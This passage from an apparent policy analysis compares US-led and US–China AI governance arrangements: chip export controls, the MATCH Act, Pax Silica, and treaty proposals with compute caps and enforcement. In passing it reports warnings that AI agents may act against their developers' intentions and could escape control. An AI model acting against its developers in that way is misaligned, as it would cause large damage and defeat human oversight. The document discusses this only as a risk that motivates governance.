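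Of the coalitions the United States has led, this one came closest to a limit on compute, but the limit applied only to other countries. It was more like a ration than the joint cap that Finke examines, because the United States set every other country's share and did not promise to restrain itself.

Countries in the middle group resented their rank. India, Singapore and the UAE objected that the framework would keep them at least a generation behind the most advanced AI, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Poland was in the middle group, although Germany, another NATO and EU member, was in the top one. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, shortly before companies were due to start complying, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The framework therefore provides no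 evidence about whether countries would have accepted its conditions to get more chips.

### The rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department formally repealed the framework on 16 November 2026 in a rule about remote access. Earlier controls had stopped the shipment of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but the law was less clear about whether those companies could rent the same chips in a third country. The government had advised that selling computing power was a service and therefore outside the export rules.

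Under the new rule, a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide a Chinese company with more than a certain amount of computing power. The same applies to companies from about twenty other countries, including Russia and Iran. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Companies train frontier models on far more chips than that.

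The control continues after delivery. A foreign data centre needs American permission if it later begins to rent its chips to a Chinese company above the threshold, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This makes chip deliveries easier to use as a continuing incentive, because the United States claims a say over the chips for as long as the recipient uses them, whereas a state paid in money can keep it and leave the coalition. The United States cannot easily switch the chips off, so its main threat is to stop future deliveries.

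It is uncertain whether the Commerce Department has the authority to do this. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), notes that the Bureau had earlier supported a bill to give it this authority, apparently because it thought it needed one. Foreign data centres may comply anyway, since few would risk losing access to Nvidia's chips while a court decided.

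The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk of diversion to China. The department will judge applications partly by how well each country controls its own exports and cooperates with American enforcement, which gives the five countries a reason to bring their rules closer to American ones. American companies operating there can avoid the licence by sending monthly reports, but local companies cannot. This puts a Singaporean data centre operator at a disadvantage to American competitors in its own country.

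Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes how the controls affect two more partners, the UAE and Israel. Chips for the UAE need a licence unless every company involved is preapproved, and Israeli designers of advanced chips face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. Singapore, the UAE and Israel had all just signed a declaration with the United States on protecting AI supply chains together.

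### Pressing allies to align

A bill in Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would give Japan, the Netherlands and other allies a deadline to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China. If they missed it, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' machines. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence act. The bill had not yet become law, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century.

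The Senate version allows 150 days for diplomacy, with one possible extension of 90 days. The House version allows 240 days and bars the administration from accepting allied rules that would achieve less than the American ones. Both cover deep ultraviolet machines that the Dutch do not yet restrict. An earlier draft would have barred ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but late in the negotiations lawmakers changed this to allow servicing with American permission.

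An ally's choice under this bill resembles Mexico's before it asked for a trade agreement. If the ally aligns, it loses most of its sales to China but keeps control over its own licences, and if it refuses, it loses both. So it should align, although it would be better off if the United States had never made the demand. This argument holds only if the United States can enforce its rules on foreign companies. It has leverage over ASML, which needs American parts and customers.

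IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales this year, down from 29.1 per cent in 2025. Under the theory of side payments, the United States would compensate the Netherlands, because the United States has the larger stake in denying China these machines. The MATCH Act uses a penalty instead, which costs the United States less and leaves the Dutch worse off.

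The Dutch government has asked Congress and the administration to drop the bill. The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said on a visit to Beijing in November that he was focused on stopping it (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The Dutch object that each country is responsible for its own security policy, and prefer to judge export licences one by one. Germany and the EU have also objected. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, says Europe's main security problem is Russia, so it has a smaller stake in an embargo on China.

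China could penalise allied companies for complying with export controls. In April 2026 it issued regulations that let it fine foreign companies, freeze their assets and restrict their trade if they carry out foreign laws it considers improper. ASML has warned its shareholders of "conflicting regulations and legal liabilities". COCOM's members rarely had to fear losing much trade with the Soviet Union, but a Dutch or Japanese company can now lose a large market whether or not it complies.

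Critics also think the bill would hasten the Chinese self-sufficiency in chipmaking tools that it is meant to prevent. Local suppliers' share of China's market for these tools has already risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter this year, Hindustan Times reports, and ASML uses its Chinese revenue to stay ahead of them. Defenders of the controls can reply that Chinese factories are struggling with the tools they have. Industry insiders estimate that about 40 per cent of the factories' chips are usable, half the normal rate. Both claims can be true, because a ban can slow China for some years and still make it self-sufficient sooner.

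Amuse on X opposes the bill because a fixed deadline deprives the president of concessions he could trade for cooperation. This is a reasonable point, but a president who can make concessions to the Netherlands can also make them to China, as the H200 sales showed. The same defence bill may narrow that freedom. The AI Overwatch Act, which congressional leaders have also cleared, would ban sales of newer Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If both measures pass, the United States would at least be legally bound to part of the restraint it demands from its allies. If Ikenberry's argument is right, this would probably make the demand easier to accept.

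### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, the other American coalition, requires much less of its members. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply of everything AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. According to KBS World's *Pax Silica*, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed the founding declaration with the United States, while the Netherlands and the UAE attended without signing. VOA (2026) leaves Britain off its list of founders.

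India, Qatar, the UAE and others joined the coalition in the following months, and the EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands signed on 23 June 2026. XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica* reported that the total would reach 24 that week, although a list in The National on 25 June has 21 names. Taiwan fabricates almost all leading AI chips, but it has taken part without signing and so is formally outside the coalition devoted to their supply.

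States could join Pax Silica easily because its founding declaration is not binding. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommend starting with strict rules and few members, but Pax Silica started with hardly any rules and is trying to add them now that it has many members.

Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity on 15 November 2026: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). It is unclear whether they did.

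The text, which Tulsa Today printed, mostly defines what the signatories should protect. "Sensitive technologies" include goods, software, materials and knowledge that would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. "Critical infrastructure" includes the ports, energy systems and networks on which AI supply chains depend. The signatories call protecting both "a shared endeavor" and reaffirm that they will cooperate in enforcing "our respective policies". The text includes no common list of controlled goods, budget, deadline or penalty.

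The State Department proposed five working groups to turn this into practice:

1. policies that favour innovation
2. the adoption of AI in important sectors
3. cooperation on supply chains
4. safe harbours and hubs for supply chain security
5. AI security and resilience

The American text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's official name for AI, and a footnote explains that for some signatories the term means artificial intelligence. Ten governments could therefore sign the text without agreeing on a name for the technology, which suggests that signing required little harmonisation.

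The definitions could still become useful. If one signatory lets a sensitive technology leak, the others' precautions are wasted, as with efforts against money laundering. Caparrós and Finus found that unequal states need payments to cooperate on such problems, but the declaration provides no money for a member that lacks inspectors or customs officers.

Members get some benefits. The Atlantic Council describes "concierge" services that help them buy American AI products, and Helberg has announced a scheme called Pax Pass to speed their shipments through Panama. At least three members have also promised the coalition investment from their sovereign wealth funds. But foreign companies appear to be ineligible for the US government's programme for exporting packages of American AI products, which makes the offer less attractive to partners that want to become suppliers as well as customers.

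The main American arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | What partners get | What becomes common | What binds | Limit on compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied chip controls | Control over their own licences | Restrictions on equipment for China | Each country's law, backed by American claims | Indirect, on China and other targets |
| AI Diffusion Framework (never enforced) | Chips, in amounts that depend on rank | Data centre security | American law | National limits for the middle group |
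| Rule of November 2026 | Chips, if licensed | Checks on data centre customers | American law | On what Chinese and similar companies can rent |
| Pax Silica | Help with buying and shipping | Definitions | Nothing legally | None |

None of the four coalitions limits American compute or obliges anyone to test a frontier model before release. In their texts, "security" means keeping technology from rivals and protecting infrastructure from attack. In some respects Pax Silica works against safety rules. At its June summit, 35 signatories approved a separate statement promising to promote regulation favourable to innovation, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026). Helberg told the summit that governments should approach AI mainly as an opportunity and not through restriction.

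China objects to the coalition itself. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that after the San Francisco signing, China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and opposed "exclusive groupings". The State Department had earlier said that Pax Silica was not meant to isolate any country, and the declaration does not mention China. But the remote access rule came out at almost the same time and was plainly directed at Chinese companies. The United States and China were also preparing talks on AI safety that week, so the United States has not broken with China completely, and joining Pax Silica does not commit other states to do so.

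### What dependence can cost a partner

In June 2026, the month the EU joined Pax Silica, the Commerce Department forced the American company Anthropic to disable its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The National reports that, according to Anthropic, the department was worried that someone might break into the models and misuse them. A State Department representative defended the order by saying that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies are compatible, and that Pax Silica is based on that understanding.

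The order applied to everyone abroad, including allies. A British hospital or a Japanese company that had built its work around one of these models would have lost access to it, whatever its government had signed. Staying out of Pax Silica would not have helped them either. Europe's dependence comes from its lack of comparable models and would exist without the declaration, although infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica* describes the EU's membership as a form of vassalage.

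Access to a model is the least secure of the benefits the United States can offer. A customer who uses a model over the internet keeps nothing when the supplier switches it off, unlike Stafford and Trager's laggard, which keeps the knowledge it has received. Chips are somewhat safer because those already in a foreign data centre keep working if shipments stop, although the November rule gives their owners less freedom to choose customers. A state with its own chips and a copy of a model's weights can still run that model if it loses access to a supplier's, but the model it holds may be less capable.

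## Proposed AI agreements led by the United States and its allies

The United States already decides who may buy advanced chips, but it does not require buyers to develop AI safely. Several proposals would add that condition. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) takes its model from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech proposing to promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes several institutions that would work together, including an agreement on chip sales and a joint project to train frontier models. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a coalition of democracies. Amodei runs Anthropic, which would have to follow the coalition's rules but would also gain if Chinese competitors could not buy chips.

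| | Chips for Peace | Secure Chips Agreement | Allied training project | Coalition of democracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Founders** | The United States and its democratic allies | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | The United States, its allies and AI companies | Democracies with common values |
| **Commitments** | Regulate frontier AI, share its benefits, keep dangerous models from outsiders | Sell advanced chips only to states with certified regulation | Train frontier models together under strict security | Test models under compatible rules, defend one another, reject repression by AI |
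| **Payment** | Model access, computing power, training or money | Chips, and help from an international agency | Use of the models | Free trade in chips and chipmaking tools |
| **Penalty** | Expulsion and loss of chips | No large purchases of advanced chips | Rival projects may lose access to new chips | No chips or chipmaking tools |
| **Route of entry** | Open to most states that accept the rules | Certification, which a state can regain after losing it | Agreement with the founders, perhaps after joining the chip agreement | Like-minded democracies first, then others that meet the standards |

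### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe's three commitments are meant to support one another. Regulating frontier AI is expensive for a state and slows it down, so the coalition compensates it with a share of the benefits. A state outside the coalition could undercut the members by allowing what they forbid, so the members deny it chips, large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models. The common rules apply only to models that could contribute to a catastrophe, and each member regulates other models as it likes.

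The Montreal Protocol also combined payments with a trade ban. Countries that gave up CFCs could soon buy cheap substitutes, but a country that holds back a profitable AI model may have nothing to replace it with. Losing access to AI chips is also a harsher penalty. As O'Keefe points out, the chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so a state denied them loses much more than the ability to build something dangerous.

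Members would write the common standards into their own laws, and international inspectors, other members and American intelligence would look for breaches. O'Keefe expects the arrangement to resemble a new COCOM at first, and says allies may later want procedures that restrain the more powerful members. A veto like COCOM's would do this, but the United States would have to give up some of its current power over foreign companies.

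O'Keefe acknowledges weaknesses in the design. It works best if private companies develop frontier AI, because a government may be lenient with its own projects. The design also needs a large budget, which states may not provide. And if China learned to make enough advanced chips and did not join, the threat of exclusion would be much weaker. Huawei's output is still far below Nvidia's, so the threat remains strong for now.

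### Chips for certified states

In Belfield's design, an international AI agency would set standards for frontier AI and certify each state's regulation. Members could export large quantities of the newest AI chips only to certified states. The NPT similarly ties exports of nuclear material to inspections. Belfield proposes four stages:

1. Every advanced chip gets an identity number, and sellers record each transfer in a registry.
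2. Auditors make random checks, and the last recorded holder is responsible for a missing chip.
3. Manufacturers add hardware that can confirm a chip's location or stop it from working without approval.
4. Suppliers refuse to sell chips to states that do not take part in the agency.

The registry could begin with reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. Belfield argues that a state could not stockpile enough chips to escape the agreement for long, because each new generation makes the previous one uncompetitive at the frontier.

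He expects the supplier states to join because they will not want developers to leave for a "compute haven" with no rules. Unlike a money-laundering haven, a compute haven needs the chips that the coalition withholds. Withholding them therefore both punishes the haven and removes its means of evasion, although a state that already has many chips could hold out for some years.

Belfield acknowledges that the agreement could seem as unfair as the NPT, because it divides states into those allowed a dangerous capability and those that are not. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip importers that might resent it. He replies that American controls already affect the whole world market, while his agreement would offer excluded states a way to regain access to it. This reply works better for China than for Poland, because Poland has faced no national limit on chip imports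 since the United States dropped the AI Diffusion Framework.

A greater difficulty is that the United States would have to qualify. Belfield assumed that it would keep tightening its rules, starting from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Amodei welcomes a newer order as a small step towards a larger government role, but still wants a law requiring testing. If the United States had no binding rules to certify, it would have to exempt itself, as it did from parts of the global minimum tax. The other members would then follow rules that did not apply to the most advanced developers.

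Timing is another problem. The IAEA needed about thirteen years to agree on its model inspection agreement, and Belfield thinks the institutions he proposes could take years or decades. Amodei thinks another year or two of progress at the current rate would probably produce AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If he is right, the chip registry might be ready in time, but the agency probably would not be.

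### A joint project to train frontier models

Belfield's most ambitious proposal is for the United States, its allies and AI companies to train frontier models together. He takes as his model the programme that developed the F-35 fighter, in which a partner's contribution determines how much technology it receives and how early. The AI project would go through five phases:

1. The partners agree on funding, companies and a site, and promise to buy the next generation of chips.
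2. They build a data centre, train a frontier model and give the participants access.
3. If this works, they repeat it on a larger scale.
4. They absorb the remaining private and national projects, perhaps by arranging for suppliers to sell new chips only to the joint project.
5. They negotiate arms control agreements with adversaries.

Belfield compares this project with a private one and a purely national one, and ranks it first for legitimacy, safety and peaceful intent, second for security and last for feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, but there are clear reasons for the first places. Several governments would debate the project in public, and a leader would find it hard to plan a surprise attack because many partners would have to know about it. A single project with a large lead would also have less reason to rush.

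The United States would gain money, chip suppliers and researchers, but probably would not give its partners a vote. Belfield considers consensus, majority voting and votes weighted by contribution, and expects the American government would reject all three because it could be outvoted or blocked. Allies could object or withdraw.

Being able to withdraw protects an ally only while the project still needs its help. During the Second World War, Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the American atomic bomb project. The United States excluded them from decisions and denied them the bomb after the war. An ally that gives its best researchers to an AI project could likewise have nothing left to withhold.

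As a possible safeguard, chips could prevent a training run from starting until several parties have approved it electronically. Belfield discusses this feature for chips in general, and allies could use it as a veto. But he expects the data centres to be in the United States and American security agencies to guard them, so the United States might eventually find a way around the feature.

### Which payments the giver can take back

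All of these designs rely partly on side payments. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, divide the options into resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money. For a coalition that has to respond to breaches, the options differ as follows:

| Payment | What it costs the giver | What the giver can do after a breach |
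|---|---|---|
| Physical chips | Scarce computing power | Stop future deliveries |
| Computing over the internet | Scarce computing power | Cut it off |
| Use of a model over the internet | Running costs and some competitive advantage | Cut it off |
| A copy of a model's weights | Control over who uses and changes the model | Almost nothing |
| Technical training | Teachers and money, and perhaps future competitors | Stop further training |
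| A share of revenue | Company profits or tax revenue | Stop future payments |

The easier a payment is to withdraw, the better it suits the giver and the more it exposes the recipient. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country could build its public services around a foreign model and then face demands unrelated to AI safety. An agreement could limit this danger by listing the breaches that justify withdrawing a payment and letting a body other than the giver decide whether a breach has occurred.

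Access is also worth little to some states a coalition might want to attract. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet, and chips are of little use without electricity and engineers. Money is more flexible, but rich countries have a poor record of providing it. In 2023 only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid.

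Sharing compute can also spread the capability the agreement is supposed to limit. In a hypothetical case where training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips and the coalition gives ten states 20,000 each, no recipient could train the model alone, but five could together. Dennis and colleagues add that having more developers at the frontier may increase the pressure to skip safety tests. New chips could also narrow the gap between leader and laggard, whereas Stafford and Trager's technology-sharing deal keeps that gap constant.

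A coalition could instead provide computing power only for running approved models. Cloud companies might check that customers are not training new ones, or manufacturers could limit how fast chips exchange data, making it harder to link them for a large training run. These limits would only partly work, because extra computing power also improves an existing model's answers. Sharing revenue instead of computing power avoids most of this problem. Recipients could spend the money on AI, but they would still have to buy the most advanced chips from coalition members.

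### Democracies first

Amodei's coalition would try to steadily increase both the benefits of joining and the disadvantages of staying out, much as Prussia did to expand its customs union. The coalition could deny chips to outsiders, while members would share chips and chipmaking tools freely. Members would also coordinate their testing of AI models for dangers involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Amodei would base national regulation on the American aviation authority, so a government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed these tests.

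In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like that of employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November, Amodei (2026) followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which gives principles for legislation and lists voluntary steps by Anthropic.

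Amodei insists that China must not overtake the democracies during a slowdown, which limits how much they can slow down alone. If China continues at full speed, each month of delay shortens the coalition's lead by a month, so working at half speed for two years would shorten it by one year. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities, but Finke puts the American lead at only about seven months. Anthropic argues that tighter controls on chips and on copying American models could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would be just enough for the delay Amodei hopes for.

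If China depends on American discoveries, the coalition would lose less of its lead by slowing down, because China would slow down too. But the plan still needs the chip controls to work first, so that the coalition can enlarge its lead before using it to make time for safety. A government that has worked hard for a lead may then prefer to keep it.

Critics have attacked the membership test as well. Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's president, Xi Jinping, called the plan a "Cold War playbook", and that the state-run Global Times accused Amodei of trying to exclude China from AI governance. China has an obvious interest in objecting, but a test based on political values does not measure how safely a state develops AI. An authoritarian state with strict safety rules would have to wait to join, even though a democracy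 with weak ones could be a founding member.

Amodei would answer that repression by AI is one of the harms the coalition exists to prevent. That is a good reason to require safeguards against repression, but a weaker reason to treat democracy as a substitute for safety. His proposal is more open than the slogan suggests, since he would admit less aligned countries that meet the standards and hopes the whole world will eventually join. But "common values" is vague enough that existing members could keep adding conditions, as some European Union members have done to candidate countries.

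The test could also exclude useful partners. Pax Silica includes the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, which are not democracies but have money for data centres. If they had to wait to join Amodei's coalition, they would have more reason to work with China. O'Keefe avoids the issue by leaving open whether only democracies may join.

Other critics think the standards are too low. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. He also objects that Anthropic, by competing at the frontier to set a good example, encourages others to race. If he is right, a coalition that followed Amodei's rules perfectly could still build an AI system it could not control.

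### Does the United States value restraint most?

The United States has the capacity to lead such a coalition, with more than 71 per cent of the world's AI compute. One payer could hold an agreement of any size together if it had 71 per cent of the total stake, but a country's stake is what it gains from restraint, not its share of compute. To pay the others, the United States would have to gain far more than they do from each unit of restraint.

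National income gives a rough idea of how hard it is to hold a coalition together with payments. Suppose the United States forms a coalition with the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea, Australia and Taiwan. If each member's stake were proportional to its economy, the American share would be a little under half, but it would have to be about two-thirds for payments to hold all eight members together. The condition is easier to meet if a member that leaves also loses access to chips, which is why the designs combine payments with denial of access.

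Denying chips to countries outside the coalition cannot make the United States restrain itself, however. Its government may want other countries to hold back simply because that preserves its advantage. If so, it has good reason to lead such a coalition but little reason to accept limits on its own models. Another reason to resist limits is that American companies build many of the leading models and would have to give up the most.

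Some evidence from 2026 suggests that Americans increasingly value restraint. According to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government in July to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. Alberto reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal in September. The government's talks with China on AI also suggest that it sees some shared danger.

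Its other actions suggest the opposite. Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Helberg said much the same in his speech to the Pax Silica summit. The June order that cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models shows that it is willing to control who uses a dangerous model, which is different from agreeing not to build one.

The people who set American policy mostly describe AI as a contest to win, and those who asked for restraint are not among them. The European Union has a binding law that covers frontier models. This suggests that the United States does not yet value joint restraint more than its partners do, so it is doubtful that it would pay for these designs. That could change quickly. Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months, AI agents acting against their developers' intentions could cause hundreds of billions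 of dollars in damage. A government that had lived through such an event would probably place more value on preventing another.

The United States and its allies might also trade restrictions on their own industries. The Dutch government could block more sales of chipmaking machines to China, as the United States wants, and the United States could in return accept binding tests for its own frontier models. Neither would have to pay the other, and each could withdraw its concession if the other broke the deal. But the United States has little reason to offer this while Congress thinks it can get Dutch cooperation by threatening ASML.

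### Dependence or a separate supply

Supporters of an American-led agreement can reply that partners will accept dependence if the access is good enough. Britain has carried its nuclear weapons on American missiles for decades, and many allies fly the F-35 although the United States controls much of the technology. The rapid growth of Pax Silica also supports this argument, although joining it requires very little.

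Partners may accept an agreement even if it does not make them better off. Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through ordinary trade, then relax the restriction in exchange for concessions. This resembles the go-it-alone power that Gruber described. Partners that join for this reason may comply reluctantly and look for alternatives.

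Mid-sized powers could instead build their own supply. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of such countries could produce frontier models, although it puts the European Union's share of the world's AI compute at only 5 per cent. Belfield imagines a project that combines Dutch and East Asian chip suppliers, British and Canadian researchers, and electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He calls it very much a second-best option, because the East Asian partners depend on the United States for defence against China. The United States could also use the American parts in ASML's machines to obstruct the project.

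Such a project could matter even if it never caught up. Suppose, for illustration, that an ally values access to American AI at 10. If it has no alternative, it will accept rules that impose a burden of almost 10, but if its own supply is worth 6, it will accept a burden of no more than 4. An ally may therefore build a weaker system partly to bargain for a better place in the American one. The United States would then have to ask for less, pay more or give its partners a vote.

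## Proposed AI agreements led jointly by the United States and China

The United States can press its allies to accept limits on frontier AI, but it has far less power to press China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused its own development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A lasting limit on compute therefore needs both countries, and they have to get all the others to join or restrain those that refuse.

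China's membership would also make exclusion a stronger penalty, because outsiders could not turn to Chinese chips instead of American ones. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar advantage when they colluded against the spread of nuclear weapons.

A single dominant member can decide what restraint is worth to it and then pay or pressure the others to comply, but two leaders must first restrain each other, because neither will keep to a limit that its main rival ignores.

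Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model this problem for two identical countries. Each can develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks) at a normal pace, or accelerate by spending less on safety. Suppose that being first is worth 20 more than being second, and that accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 30 percentage points, which is worth 6 to it. If accelerating also costs each country 4 in expected harm from accidents and misuse, the country that does it is still 2 better off. But if both accelerate, their chances are equal again and each has lost 8. If the expected harm is 7 instead of 4, neither gains by accelerating, whatever the other does. (The numbers are invented.)

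Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries are likely to accelerate when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk, and that cooperation is more stable when the risk is greater. In their basic model, one of the two countries is certain to succeed, so the model can compare a fast race with a slower one but not with a halt. The two countries are also identical, so the model leaves out the American lead.

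Having only two leaders makes enforcement easier in one respect, since in Barrett's example the threat of retaliation was credible between two states but not among three. However, retaliation takes time, and a state that secretly finished a decisive AI system might never face it. The two leaders would therefore have to detect a breach long before such a system was finished.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

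Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, wrote a full draft of such an agreement. They want no one to build superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can do so safely, which could take decades. They admit that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections could leak secrets and that industry would bear heavy costs.

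The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could admit other states later. The council would appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which would coordinate inspections and adjust the limits. In an emergency, the head could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The council could act only unanimously, and the United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions. The two countries could also amend the agreement for every member, while the others could only make recommendations. In return, the council members would fund the regular budget.

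The draft limits the number of operations, or individual calculations, that developers may use to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve, and only listed methods are allowed |
| Above 10²⁴ | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

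Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would have prevented it. Between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. Companies could keep running these models but could use no more than 10²³ operations to train them further.

The draft sets low limits because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over two years. The draft therefore also restricts research into better general-purpose training methods and more efficient AI chips, which goes much further than the cap Finke examines.

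Members would have to put every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running continuously at a realistic speed, they would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could therefore train a small model, but breaking the main ban would be impractical.

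Each member would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. The 120-day deadline looks optimistic, since the drafters say some countries might first have to build more space for the chips.

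### What smaller states would give and get

The same limits apply to all members, but the United States and China have more power to enforce them. A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need approval from an American and a Chinese inspector. The two countries would also interview AI researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. France would have no corresponding rights over American or Chinese companies.

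In return, members could buy AI chips with a presumption of approval, while outsiders would normally get none. Chipmaking equipment would need the council's unanimous consent even for members. This rule is stricter because chips last only a few years, whereas a member could use the equipment to build a factory and keep it after leaving the agreement. Outsiders could still rent computing power in member countries, under monitoring.

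A state with no frontier developers could accept this bargain easily, because it was not going to train frontier models and could keep using existing ones. France, Japan and South Korea would give up more, in return for chips they can already buy. Their incentive to join would mainly be to avoid losing that access, as in Gruber's account of go-it-alone power.

The supplier states have more leverage because the coalition would need the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan to monitor chip production. Yet none of them would be on the council at first. The drafters leave later seats to negotiation and expect that states with leverage over AI development may get them. They suggest copying the nuclear arrangements for Taiwan, whose status China disputes. Taiwan is not a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts inspections under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

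If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, the coalition would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The proposal cites the American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear programme as precedents.

A state that never signed would not have consented to any of this. The draft appeals to the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, but many governments deny that this right covers an attack on a threat that is still distant. Bombing a data centre would also be far more dangerous in a country with nuclear weapons, so the threat of force would be least credible against the two states that lead the coalition.

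### Leaving the agreement

A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year it would have to hand over or disable all its large AI clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it would still face sabotage or attack if other states had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

Terms that make leaving costly could deter a state from joining. Suppose a government values the agreement at 10 but sees a 20 per cent chance that it will later want to leave, and leaving would mean losing data centres and factories worth 60. The expected loss is 12, so joining would leave it 2 worse off.

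One of the drafters has replied to critics that staying out would not be attractive either, because outsiders would get no AI chips or would risk having their projects disrupted. In the example, if losing access to chips by staying out would leave the government 15 worse off, it should join. The same drafter said they had little confidence in the particular withdrawal terms and expected states to negotiate hard over them.

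The exit terms could hold small states in the coalition, but not the United States and China, whose departure would matter most. If the United States decided to leave, nobody could make it dismantle its data centres, and it would not need the coalition's permission to buy chips that its own companies design. China would be more vulnerable to losing foreign chips, but it could still refuse to give up those it had.

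The drafters mention stronger measures that they left out of the text. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips. New chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working. The data centres could also be in third countries that would seize them if their owner withdrew from the agreement. These measures would bind the founders too, but a government could use a switch in an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan.

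Critics have also asked why either leader would make the first move. The American government could dismiss a Chinese proposal as a trick to slow the United States down, and a president would have to persuade political and business allies to give up power. The drafters reply that their agreement is meant for a world where some leaders are already very worried about superintelligence. In the language of coalition theory, both powers must first see a large stake in joint restraint. The draft describes what they could do then, but the agreement would not create that stake.

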